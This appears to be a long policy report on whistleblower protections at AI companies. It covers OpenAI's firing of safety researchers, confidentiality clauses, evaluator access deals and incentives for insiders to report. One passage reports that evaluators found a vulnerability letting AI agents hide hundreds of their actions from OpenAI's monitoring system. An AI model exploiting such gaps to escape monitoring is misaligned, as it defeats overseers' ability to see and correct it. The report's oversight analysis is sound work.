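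OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI added that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

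The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and nobody told them in writing what they had supposedly mishandled. Balesni called the dismissals a pretext. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reprints a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its actual objection unclear. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

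Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without repeating the secret. But it could have told each researcher privately what they were accused of disclosing, when and to whom, because anyone who had leaked a secret would already know it. If the researchers are right that OpenAI never did so, that is the weakest part of its case. The researchers' own case is weakest on their use of disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The messages may have been innocent, but the record that could have shown this is gone.

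California's SB 53 might protect what insiders tell managers about a catastrophic danger, but it does not list outside evaluators, such as METR, among the recipients of protected reports. Someone who reports a danger only to METR therefore depends on the company's permission, and the company may later dispute what it permitted.

Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but anyone who believed his account would have reason to be afraid. The phone searches could also discourage people with no connection to the case, because an employee's phone may contain a report to a regulator. At the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on its models until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity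 incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Google DeepMind's dispute with its British staff involved no comparable secret. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch published a term from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, and wrote that it made no exception for protected disclosures. The same day Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise the company. IBTimes UK reports that her interview prompted current staff to check their contracts.

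Google kept its ban on disparaging the company in existing contracts and conceded only a narrower ban in new ones. A spokesperson said on 3 November that the company had removed the part that applies after employment, so new employees still may not disparage Google while they work there. Google also pointed out that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels.

A court might hold Google to its promise not to enforce the clause against employees who leave. However, an employee who left in five years would have to set an internal message, from an executive who may no longer work there, against a signed contract. Staff have asked for amended contracts to give them legal certainty. One of them doubted that the ban was enforceable, and so thought its purpose was to intimidate people.

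British law already voids a non-disparagement clause where it would stop a protected disclosure, but the clause can also keep employees from learning that they have something to disclose. Researchers often discover that a worry is serious by arguing about it in public with people at other companies. An employee who avoids all criticism of her employer may never find out that someone at another company has seen the same fault. Google could protect all its trade secrets with an ordinary confidentiality agreement, so banning criticism as well adds very little security.

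### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, two months after the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms became public, lawyers for a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's confidentiality agreements. The complaint relied on a rule that forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for a tip.

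An agreement's wording can violate this rule even if the company has never used it against anyone. The lawyers asked the commission to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements, make the company tell current and former staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

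No fine or formal finding against OpenAI over these agreements appears to have become public. The commission does not usually confirm investigations, so this does not mean that it rejected the complaint. It has punished other employers under the same rule. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that made no exception for reports to the commission. Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 for making departing staff waive whistleblower awards.

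OpenAI published its reporting policy three months after the complaint and stated that staff may go to government agencies. The complaint may have contributed, though the company was also under pressure from the press and Congress. The rule protects only tips about securities violations, so it covers a tip about a dangerous model only if the company has misled investors about the danger.

### Giving a trade secret to the government

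The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects anyone, including contractors and consultants, from liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer who leaves it out of an employee's agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

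The engineer who found the skipped test could use this immunity to send the computing log to the attorney general, because a large developer that ignores its own published framework breaks California law. The tester could not use it, because the danger she found broke no law, so she would have to describe the danger without revealing any trade secret. The immunity doesn't prevent an employer from dismissing someone, and it doesn't apply to disclosures to METR or a newspaper.

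Congress could protect the tester by adding the reporting of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to the purposes that the Act allows. This would add little risk for companies, because the information would still go only to officials and lawyers who must keep it confidential. A company could fairly object that officials also leak, and that some of them later work for its competitors.

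That objection makes the choice of recipient important. The government office that LawAI proposes would need vetted staff, secure storage and a rule that people see only what their task requires. Even careful recipients are targets for theft. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

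An office could reduce the risk by receiving information in stages. A researcher worried about an opaque model would first report the effect, for example that monitors can read 40 per cent of its reasoning steps, down from 90 per cent for the previous model. The office would ask for the architecture only if it could not judge the danger without it. Balesni's account of removing secrets from his proposal suggests that an insider can separate the effect from the architecture. Staged reporting will not always work, because a skilled reader may guess the method from the effect, and an official may need to see the design to know whether the measurement is sound.

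### Evaluators with a desk in the company

A company can also let the recipient work inside the company. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Unlike METR, which is there at Anthropic's invitation, bank examiners have legal powers and answer to a government.

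Staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This rule is the most valuable part of the arrangement for insider reporting, because an engineer can mention a missing test to METR over lunch as part of her job, without having to decide to become a whistleblower.

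The rule excludes customer data, material covered by legal privilege and model architectures. Anthropic excludes architectures because it thinks they are especially likely to leak, and a leaked design could save a competitor months of work. But if the OpenAI researchers are right, a model's architecture may be what makes it dangerous. An Anthropic engineer who thought that a new design hid the model's reasoning could tell METR that monitoring had become worse, but not why. METR would then have to find the effect by testing. A company that sends safety complaints to its lawyers might also claim that legal privilege bars METR from seeing the complaints.

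OpenAI had tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and kept its devices on the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

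In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire give them less access than that. The evaluators can see some unreleased models, source code and training data, but not the internal messaging system. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

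That condition makes Apollo nearly useless as a channel for a frightened employee, since OpenAI would learn about her before she explained the problem. Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. This term protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over what reaches the public.

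OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the work but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If so, an assessor could spend four months at OpenAI and have no reason to notice that it had skipped a release test.

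Companies also choose their evaluators, and no law sets the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, although Anthropic disputed this as a description of all its discussions and OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators. An observer would deter evaluators from stealing designs, but staff would not confide in an evaluator while the observer was present. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. The EU's code of practice does not resolve the matter, because it calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note.

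Rules about what a company can redact matter as much as rules about who gets access. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. A communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation, so it should have no part in deciding what is secret. A better rule would let a company remove a method but not a finding, and would require the published report to mark each cut and give the category of information removed. For serious findings, a second cleared reader could compare the full and published versions. This adds another possible source of leaks, but without it the public has to trust the company's judgement about its own secrets.

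### Reporting on classified military work

Google announced a classified AI deal with the Pentagon in April 2026, and Liguori named it among her reasons for leaving. An employee who learns classified details of such work can't lawfully disclose them to a journalist, METR or even her own lawyer unless the recipient has the necessary clearance. Who can lawfully receive them depends on her employer.

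| Who has the information | Who may lawfully receive it |
|---|---|
| Employee of a US defence contractor | The Defense Department's inspector general; officials who oversee the contract; members and committees of Congress, through a secure channel; a cleared manager with the job of investigating |
| Employee or contractor of a US intelligence agency | The agency's inspector general and, through that office, the intelligence committees of Congress |
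| Member of the US armed forces | The chain of command; an inspector general; a member of Congress, through a secure channel |
| Employee of a British government contractor | Authorised officials of the ministry that placed the contract |

The American law on defence contractors is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it has no threshold of 50 casualties. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and of breaches of law connected with the contract. Whether "public" includes foreign civilians near a battlefield is uncertain. The law does not cover contractors' work for intelligence agencies.

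Intelligence staff can use a separate procedure for an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of law in an intelligence activity. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence did not forward a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine within the seven days. The inspector general told Congress that the complaint existed.

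Britain is stricter, because the Official Secrets Act 1989 provides no public-interest defence and a worker who commits an offence by making a disclosure loses employment-law protection for it. In either country, the safest first step for a worker is to send a message with no classified content, saying only that they have a concern about a named contract and need a secure way to explain it.

These routes help only people who know how the military uses a model. Once a model is on a classified network, the developer's engineers may never see the questions that soldiers ask it. Analysts and officers then have the relevant knowledge, so a monitoring system that recruits informants only among the developer's staff will miss them. Every recipient in the table also belongs to the state whose conduct is in question, though Congress is the most independent of them. An employee who told an international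 inspectorate instead would normally be committing a crime, unless national law had first made the exception that Rotblat wanted.

### A clause for every contract

A company can remove much of the uncertainty itself, because the owner of a trade secret can consent to its disclosure. A carve-out (a written exception to the promise of secrecy) could put this consent in every employment, contractor and exit agreement. Even the US government's standard secrecy agreement for people with clearances preserves their right to report to Congress and inspectors general. In plain words, a developer's clause might read:

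> Nothing you have signed with us, including any promise not to criticise us, stops you from reporting what you reasonably believe is a breach of the law, a breach of our published safety commitments or a serious danger to the public. This still applies after you leave. You may report to a government body responsible for the matter, our board's safety committee, your own lawyer or an outside evaluator on the attached list. You do not need our permission, and you do not have to tell us. You may include trade secrets, including model architectures, if the recipient needs them to understand or check the danger. You may include model weights, customers' data or instructions for causing harm only if the recipient asks for them and can store them safely. Reports to an evaluator must go through its secure channel, and the evaluator will keep a sealed copy that we cannot open. If we think you have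 broken these rules, we will tell you in writing what you disclosed, when and to whom, and we will not dismiss you for it until an independent reviewer has heard both sides. Classified information may go only to people whom the law allows to receive it.

Companies would resist the third item most, since it lets any employee give an evaluator the designs that Anthropic withholds from METR. They could let only two named people at each evaluator see these designs, and those people would agree not to work for a competitor for a year afterwards. The fifth item would slow down the dismissal of someone who really was selling secrets, so the company should be able to suspend that person's access, while still paying them in full, until the reviewer decides.

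If this clause had been in force at OpenAI, with METR on the list, it would have permitted Korbak's reports to METR about a danger, whatever OpenAI thought of their content. His use of Signal might have broken the fourth item. OpenAI could have raised that with the reviewer, but it would have had to identify the messages. A sealed copy of anything he sent through METR's own channel would have shown what he said there.

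Whether the clause covered Balesni would have depended on which organisation Greenblatt was acting for. If Balesni sent his proposal to Greenblatt as Redwood's chief scientist, and Redwood was not on the list, the clause would not have covered it. Balesni would have had to rely on OpenAI's permission and on having removed the secrets. The reviewer could have checked both by reading the permission and the document. If OpenAI could show that any of the three had given an architecture to The Information, the clause would not have protected that person, because a newspaper is not on the list.

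Wang's case falls mostly outside the clause, which covers what people disclose, not how they came to see it. The reviewer would have looked at the access logs and at her request to have her access to the inbox removed. OpenAI had said that the access itself was not the problem, so it would have had to state in writing what the problem was.

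## Dealing with loyalty, pay and fear of reprisal

Employees may not want to report a problem even when a contract clause makes it lawful to do so. The engineer who found the skipped biological-weapons test would still have to work beside the people who skipped it. Much of her pay may be in shares that would lose value in a scandal, and a resentful manager can punish her in ways that no reviewer would notice.

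### Loyalty to the group

Rotblat thought one of the hardest problems with citizen reporting was that it feels like spying on friends. Groups need loyal members to survive, so over the years they build up taboos against telling on one another. Children do not tell on their siblings, pupils shun a classmate who tells tales, and trade unionists may refuse to speak to a member who exposes unfair practices. These taboos also benefit bullies by keeping their victims quiet.

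Rotblat wanted to place a "loyalty to mankind" above these loyalties without asking people to give them up. He observed that people who join a larger group usually stay attached to the smaller ones, and that the larger group takes precedence because it offers more security. In his day the nation came first, and criminal law enforced its claim. He wanted loyalty to mankind to come before it because nuclear war and environmental damage now threatened the whole species. If Martians attacked, he wrote, people would forget their national differences in an instant, and he thought a danger of their own making should unite them too. He thought scientists had come closest to this wider loyalty, since their work already crosses borders. He also expected the stigma of informing to disappear once national and international law approved of it.

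This remedy suits a weapons laboratory, where the employer serves one nation and the weapon threatens others. It suits AI companies less well, because many of their employees already believe they are working for mankind. Jacob Coxon, who did research on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). They believe that no rival would be as careful, so Anthropic has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. An employee who believes this may conclude that a damaging report would hurt mankind by helping a less careful company win.

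That reasoning is plausible, since one developer may be more careful than another. But employees of every leading developer can make the same argument, and they cannot all be right. In an interview for Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. An inspectorate could weaken the argument by covering all the rivals and keeping reports confidential, so that reporting a fault at one company does not send its customers to another.

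Trust in colleagues can stop a report even earlier, because an employee who trusts the release team will assume that a missing test has an innocent explanation. The safety researcher Alex Turner encountered similar trust in company leaders when he tried to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recounts that senior managers told him throughout March that the leaders shared his worries and would not sign such an agreement. He wrote a heavily sourced memo explaining why they probably would, but as far as he could tell it persuaded none of the managers. Google signed in April. The managers may have been sincere. Turner argues that shares, friendships and a self-image tied to the company distort the judgement of people who stay to influence it from within.

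### Whether loyal staff speak up sooner

Loyalty can also make people speak. Albert Hirschman, the economist who distinguished voice from exit, thought loyal members were more likely to stay and complain than to leave. A loyal engineer wants the model to be safe, knows whom to ask, and can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. AIWI has collected the stories of six named insiders at AI and other technology companies. All six tried internal channels first, and each company changed something afterwards. AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, so these six may have been unusually successful.

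The podcaster Wiblin says AI companies heed objections from their staff because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that employees who decide they are working for "the bad guys" will leave and be hard to replace.

Employees at OpenAI and Google objected to military contracts in 2026, with different results. After OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, employees protested, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, though the boycott may have influenced this decision more than the staff did. Google went ahead with its own deal although about 600 employees had signed a letter against it, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Nolan (2026), in *Employee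 revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes a former employee who resigned over Project Maven in 2018 and who says that Google has since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry have further weakened employees' position.

Turner judged that Google would readily accept losing 100 ordinary research engineers, but not losing a few people it could not replace. So he focused on Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, but Google still signed its contract. Dean had left Google by early August, though nothing public connects his departure with the contract.

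If Turner is right, a company will listen to a star scientist about an issue all the staff are discussing. But the person who notices a skipped test is more likely to be a mid-level engineer or a contractor, whom the company can replace.

### Thirty people who did speak

Beri and Baker tried to find out why people report and what holds them back. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and nearly three-quarters are American. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, newspaper reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields. Where the evidence was unclear, they gave a range, with the lower end counting all unclear cases as "no" and the upper end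 counting them as "yes".

| What Beri and Baker looked for | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| A moral motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| A financial motive | 27% |
| Social pressure against reporting | 47–77% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Worry about the effect on the organisation | 7–17% |
| First report made internally | 50% |
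| Attempt to stay anonymous | 13% |
| Actual retaliation | 57–67% |
| Damage to the person's career | 43–57% |

Many of the 30 whistleblowers had mixed motives, and at least ten bore a grudge, so a recipient who rejects reports from resentful employees will miss some true ones. Harassment was the most common reprisal, but employers unjustly fired between 20 and 30 per cent of the whistleblowers, and at least four received death threats. Punishment can also frighten employees who were not punished themselves. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired say this happened to their former colleagues.

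Few of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have hesitated for fear of harming their organisation. This kind of loyalty may still matter a good deal, because the sample includes only people who spoke up and leaves out anyone who kept quiet to protect an employer.

The finding on moral motives has the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 employees know of some wrongdoing and it troubles the consciences of 900 of them. If 27 of these 900 report it, and three of the other 100 do, 90 per cent of the whistleblowers have a moral motive. Yet the troubled employees were no more likely to report it than the others, since 3 per cent of each group did.

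Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording colleagues who knew and said nothing, but the information was too sparse to publish. They also suspect that 13 per cent understates the demand for anonymity, since anonymous sources are less likely to become famous. AIWI's collection supports this suspicion, as it includes six named insiders, whose cases unfolded over years, and 16 anonymous disclosures made to journalists in about 12 months.

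### Studies of fraud and rewards

One way to reduce the bias is to start from the frauds instead of the whistleblowers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, a larger share than auditors or the securities regulator did. In healthcare, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, and frauds that nobody discovered are missing from this study too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that money leads some people to report fraud.

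Whistleblowers who stand to gain money may also care about right and wrong. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry who were suing under a law that offered them 15 to 25 per cent of the proceeds. They named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. They had an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, but half also reported health problems from the stress, such as panic attacks and insomnia, which suggests that pursuing the money was hard on them.

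Laboratory experiments allow a fairer comparison because researchers can offer a reward to one group and not to another. A review that Beri and Baker cite found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Experimental results conflict on whether payment weakens moral motives. Laboratory experiments also cannot put a participant's career at risk.

### Kokotajlo's shares

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, according to a Vox investigation that Futurism quotes. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left in April 2024, risking equity that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he was still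 bound by the confidentiality he had promised when he joined.

After Vox published the terms in May, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he had not known about the provision, that it should never have been in any document, and that he was embarrassed by it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints his statement. OpenAI also removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers. According to an online post cited by AIWI, the old terms had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. The true number of releases is probably higher, since few people announce them.

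Under Altman's promise, Kokotajlo should have kept his shares despite refusing to sign, but he could not count on that when he refused. OpenAI says it never carried out its threat to cancel shares, but the threat may have kept hundreds of people quiet. OpenAI could also threaten to keep people from selling their shares. Because it was a private company, employees could sell only when it arranged a sale, and it warned one departing employee that he could not take part in future sales unless he signed. A developer that promises never to cancel a critic's shares should also promise to let the critic sell them on the same terms as everyone else.

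### How large a reward would have to be

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities violations 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects as a result, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. Suppose reporting is certain to cost an employee a sum L, and her report leads to a fine with probability p. A reward R makes up for her loss on average if R = L ÷ p. The table uses Kokotajlo's $2 million as L.

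| Chance that the report leads to a fine | Reward needed | Fine needed if she receives 30% | Fine needed if she receives 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 million | $6.7 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $4 million | $13.3 million | $40 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $67 million | $200 million |
| 1% | $200 million | $667 million | $2 billion |

A 10 per cent chance of success may be an overestimate. In its 2024 financial year the commission rewarded 47 people, or one for every 530 tips it received. An employee with good evidence would have better odds, because many tips are worthless and awards often come years after the tip.

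Even $20 million would tempt few people in Kokotajlo's position if they had a nine in ten chance of losing most of what they owned and receiving nothing. Economists often represent this caution by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to her. On that assumption, someone risking 85 per cent of her wealth at an even chance of success would need a reward of about $15 million, not $4 million. At a 10 per cent chance, she would need about $61 trillion, which no government could pay. A modest but guaranteed payment would do far more to change her mind.

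Low fines also limit how much a whistleblower can receive. SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent share would give an employee at most $300,000 for each one. Even if success were certain, she would need seven maximum fines to recover $2 million. Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the commission pays, and setting fines large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law. Neither change would help the tester whose company lawfully gave its researchers a dangerous model, because there would be no fine to share.

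Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine also gives them a reason to wait. If the engineer reports the skipped test before the release and the company then runs it, the company may never be fined, and she would earn nothing. If she waits until the model has done damage, both the fine and her share grow.

A fixed award would avoid these problems. An AI office could collect a levy from developers and pay a set sum for information that revealed a serious danger, once it had verified the information, even if no one had broken the law. Szilard's fictional $1 million was a fixed sum. The office would have to judge how serious each danger was without the size of a fine as a guide. A fixed award would also attract false reports, but Beri and Baker argue that these do harm mainly when they succeed, because a company that expects to be fined regardless of how it behaves has less reason to obey the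 law.

### Anonymity, legal funds and colleagues

An employer cannot cancel the shares of someone it cannot identify, so anonymity protects an employee's pay as well as her job. But of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two later lost it. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that was leaked to the press. A company could use the same method to find the source of a complaint that a regulator forwards, so the regulator should question the company in its own words.

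Some people prefer to give their names, because others can then see whether the employer punishes them. People who do this will probably need a lawyer. AIWI found that at least three of its six named insiders had legal support. Even those who win in court may be left without work. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won both of his legal cases and received about £10,000, but remains unemployed.

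A legal fund should therefore cover lost income as well as lawyers' fees, and it should start paying once an independent panel finds that the reporter had reasonable cause. If one report in ten succeeds, guaranteeing $2 million to each of ten reporters costs the same as a single $20 million prize for the one who succeeds, but none of the ten has to gamble on succeeding. The fund would also pay for nine reports that lead nowhere, so the panel would have to turn away weak claims. An appeal for donations is a poor substitute because it may come after the person has had to decide. At least one person talked of raising money for Kokotajlo, but only after he had refused to sign.

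Money does little to relieve the social pressure that Beri and Baker found in about half or more of their cases. Turner tried to address this pressure before he asked Dean to confront Google's chief executive. He collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean in a day or two, and several senior employees signalled that they would also take a stand if Dean did. People who make such a promise take no risk unless the first person acts. In May 2026, British staff at Google DeepMind voted to unionise, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

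These methods work for opinions that many people already share. An engineer who is the only person to have seen the computing log cannot recruit supporters without revealing what she knows. An outside office could keep her report sealed until a second employee reports the same problem, so that neither has to come forward alone. She should be able to unseal it at any time, because a dangerous release might happen before anyone else reports.

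### Resigning in public

Several AI researchers overcame these pressures in 2026 by leaving. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma quit Anthropic in February, warning that the "world is in peril" and that the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts in September reached more than 100 million people overnight.

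Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Giving them up made him more believable, since he no longer gained from a high valuation of the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised it too. However, he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners, and an inspectorate could not have opened a case on that basis.

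Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. It speaks well of Anthropic that they felt able to write this under their own names. But they were giving opinions about the technology, and an employee might find it much harder to name a colleague who had falsified a test.

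Senator Bernie Sanders quickly responded by saying he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and Altman announced that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, citing safety concerns. The Israeli newspaper Globes (2026) leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned. Anthropic continued to prepare its own listing.

The Google employees resigned over a decision the company had already made. Turner left in June. Sofia Liguori stopped work the day after Google announced its classified contract in April, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She told the BBC that colleagues feared for their careers and felt watched, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google answered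 that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Both accounts could be accurate, because a channel that handles misconduct well may be useless to someone who objects to a lawful contract.

Turner's essay would help an investigator more than Coxon's posts would. It gives dates, names the people he approached, and describes a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight that he says Google's policy staff never evaluated. Someone with access to the company's records could check most of this.

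Resignation also removes a willing reporter from the place where breaches occur. Suppose that ten of a company's 100 testers would report a skipped test, and that three testers chosen at random see each skipped test. The chance that at least one of them would report it is about 27 per cent. If five of the willing testers resign and the company replaces them with people who would keep quiet, the chance falls to about 14 per cent.

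An inspectorate could recover some of this loss by interviewing everyone who leaves a safety or testing team and asking about particular releases. Companies should be required to arrange these interviews as a routine part of leaving, so that nobody has to take a public stand to be heard. The interviews would reach people who leave quietly and have more to say later. William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why, according to *OpenAI exodus*. Four months later he signed the open letter that asked AI companies to let their employees warn the public.

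## Working out what a report, or silence, proves

If an inspectorate interviews every tester who leaves a developer and hears nothing about skipped tests, how much that silence proves depends on how many of them would have known about a breach. The silence of 200 such people is fairly reassuring, but the silence of three means very little. Reports are also hard to interpret, because even a company that obeys every rule will occasionally attract a false one.

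### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose that n people know about a violation and that each of them independently reports it with probability p. One person stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all n stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows of a violation independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 87 per cent when 200 people know and about 10 per cent when ten do. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 list 85 core contributors, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. If those 85 people alone had known of a violation, the chance would be about 57 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real one for an AI developer.

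In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated the chance that any one person who knows a secret will expose it in a given year. He used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study (in which doctors withheld penicillin from men with syphilis) and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 to 250 in a million. Even at the higher rate, a secret known to 200 people would have a 5 per cent chance of coming out within a year and a 38 per cent chance within ten.

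These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which makes people look more likely to talk than they are. But he also counted all 30,000 of the agency's employees as knowing about the surveillance, although he thought the true number was much lower. If only 300 knew, his figure for that case is 100 times too small. His figures may also be too low because he measured public exposure, which can come years after the first report. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic work between 1992 and 1997, yet Grimes treats the secret as lasting until 1998. An inspectorate with a working channel might have heard from Whitehurst years earlier. It could also estimate p itself by staging violations, as Lewis Bohn proposed, and counting the reports.

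### Silence with a common cause

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues have the same managers, own the same shares and remember the same dismissals. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that loyalty or fear silences all 200 people, and a 60 per cent chance that they decide independently as before. The chance of a report then falls from 87 per cent to about 52 per cent (0.6 × 87), and adding witnesses cannot raise it above 60 per cent.

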